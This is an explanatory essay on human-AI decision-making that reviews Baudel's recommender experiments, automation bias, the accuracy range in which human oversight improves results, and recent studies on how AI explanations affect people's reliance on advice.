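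According to the team's slides, *ObjectivAIze* (2021), people alone were right 72.3 percent of the time and the recommender alone 75 percent. People who had the recommender's advice were right 76.0 percent of the time, which is about four more correct decisions per 100 than people alone and one more than the recommender alone.

The slides omit the number of subjects but give 95 percent confidence intervals, which run from 69.5 to 75.1 for people alone and from 75.3 to 76.8 for people with advice. These widths imply roughly 1,000 unaided decisions and 12,000 aided ones, if the team treated each decision as independent. People with advice seem to do reliably better than people alone, but their gain over the recommender is less certain, because the lower end of their interval is only 0.3 points above its score.

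### How good advice and bad advice add up

One of Baudel's examples is a man in third class. Most such men died, so a sensible person guesses that he did too, but the algorithm suggests that he survived. Suppose the person thinks the software must have picked up on something and switches to "survived". If the man in fact died, the person has given up the right answer because of the advice.

Researchers call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Baudel's team measured it in the cases where the recommender was wrong. The preprint of their study, *Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems* (2020), reports that the bad advice lowered the quality of people's decisions by 5 percent.

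If that means five percentage points, the recommender's bad advice, given in 25 of every 100 cases, loses the person a little over one correct answer. Its good advice in the other 75 cases must then add about five, since the net gain is about four. The advice helps on average, but the losses may not fall evenly. A lending algorithm that is wrong mostly about one group of customers would lead the bank's staff into the same mistakes, and according to the preprint, decision aids may amplify an algorithm's bias in this way.

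The team then tried five ways of presenting the advice. In one version people saw it only if they asked, in another they had to acknowledge it, and in a third they saw a reminder that it was right 75 percent of the time. Accuracy stayed between 76.2 and 76.6 percent for these three and the ordinary display. The slides list forced acknowledgement as the best for raw performance, but it beat advice on request by only one decision in 2,000, which is far too small a difference to justify choosing it.

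Advice on request made people better at resisting wrong recommendations. Since their overall score was about the same, they must also have missed some correct ones. A bank might accept that trade-off if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, for example when the advice is to refuse someone a loan.

### When does a person improve on the algorithm?

In a yes-or-no task, each time a person overrides an algorithm's advice, they either correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. The person and algorithm together therefore beat the algorithm alone only if more than half of the overrides are justified. Baudel's subjects narrowly achieved this with an algorithm that was right 75 percent of the time. With one that was right 80 percent of the time, they scored 0.977 times as well as the algorithm alone, or about 78 correct answers in 100 instead of 80.

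Baudel (2023), in *IN-THE-LOOP / ON-THE-LOOP*, combined this result with other people's research into a rule of thumb. An algorithm that is less than about 70 percent accurate does more harm than good as an adviser. When its accuracy is above about 80 percent, human intervention makes the results worse, at least in some tasks. In the small range between, a person and an algorithm working together can do better than either alone.

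The limits of that window depend on how accurate the person is compared with the algorithm and whether the two make different mistakes. Baudel's subjects were right 72 percent of the time on their own, and they knew nothing about the passengers that the algorithm did not. A specialist who is right 90 percent of the time could probably improve on an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time, and so could an adviser who has just learned on the phone that a customer is about to lose a job.

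The book's advice to combine people and AI becomes doubtful when the algorithm is far more accurate than the person. Suppose the algorithm is right 95 times in 100. Someone who overrides it six times and is right twice lowers the score to 93. To help, the person would have to spot the five errors without overriding many of the 95 correct answers. People also tend to lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it fail. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority's research lab, describes forecasting experiments in which participants who had seen the algorithm fail preferred human predictions, even when these had up to twice its error rate.

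It is also hard to keep people alert for rare errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and costlier for a company to motivate the people who check it. The book's subtitle refers to a world in which AI "nous dépasse" (outstrips us), and the case for combining people and AI on every decision is weakest in such a world.

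Baudel's answer was to divide the cases by the algorithm's confidence. The algorithm decides alone when its confidence is very high, a person decides when its confidence is low, and the two work together on the cases in between. This makes practical use of the confidence score that Desbiolles had praised in Watson.

In his banking example, a bank's rules flag 50,000 suspicious transactions a day, and the first reviewers spend about 16 seconds on each and dismiss around nine in ten. With machine learning, the bank can close 30 percent of the alerts automatically and send 6 percent straight to the next stage, which cuts the first reviewers' work by 36 percent. In Baudel's figures, the bank catches the same three or four frauds a day with either method. This is only partly reassuring, because the count would not include any fraud whose alert the software closed by mistake.

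There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a person in charge. A customer who is refused a loan may want someone who can explain the refusal and reverse it. A person who always agrees with the software does not provide that. Barot recounts a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but they systematically followed the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union therefore ruled that the score itself amounted to an automated decision. Desbiolles and Crédit Mutuel both promised to leave the final decision to the adviser, but that promise means little if the adviser never overrules the software.

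### Do explanations protect a person's judgment?

In 2019 Desbiolles proposed systems that show advisers the evidence behind a recommendation, as a safeguard against blind agreement. Several recent experiments have tested explanations of AI advice, with mostly discouraging results.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real entries to a health innovation challenge held by MIT Solve, a programme of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries and made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest were non-expert screeners from the community. One group worked alone, another saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and a third saw the recommendation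 with a written rationale.

Evaluators with AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. The rationales increased agreement further, but they did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone when judged against in-depth expert evaluations.

The researchers have since become more negative about the rationales. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in the latest version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that the expert panel would have kept, because they suppressed "productive overrides", the researchers' term for the justified overrides that a person and machine together need to beat the machine alone.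 The change between versions is a reason for caution about the effect on quality, but the finding that explanations increase agreement has held up.

A task much closer to the *Titanic* one gave a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. The AI was correct about 67 to 76 percent of the time, which is roughly Baudel's window. Its explanations ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive, and none made people more accurate. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often. In a further analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra agreement came in cases where the AI was wrong.

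Only 86 of the 320 participants, about 27 percent, did better than the AI whose advice they saw. Each participant answered only 20 questions, so some of those 86 were lucky. Even when the conditions for teamwork look right, most people do not do better than the AI.

Explanations may also have opposing effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people a pricing task and showed some of them which features had shaped the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's reasoning had the direct effect of reducing how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But it also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, and both of these made such switches more frequent. Desbiolles's argument accounts only for the direct effect.

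Good overall results can hide a change in how people judge. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with a design in which people test their own hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

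The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all had experts do tasks from their own work, while five of the other nine paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake. This pattern conflicts with Benk and Miller's finding on experts, and thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but results from paid online participants may well overstate automation bias among bank advisers.

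The kind of explanation matters too. In Marusich's experiment, the AI's explanations mostly repeated facts that participants could already see in a table, which gave them little new to check. Desbiolles had in mind the facts behind a recommendation, which an adviser could look up. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a case where an explanation did support independent judgment. Participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When the explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. Yet when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Bank staff who are paid by results could likewise ignore the evidence that an AI system gives them.

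Barot suggests changing the order instead, so that people form their own view before they see the software's. They can then compare the two, although they may be reluctant to change their minds. By contrast, Crédit Mutuel's email analyser shows advisers its reading of a message beside the message itself. Asking advisers to commit to an answer first would take up some of the time the bank bought the software to save.
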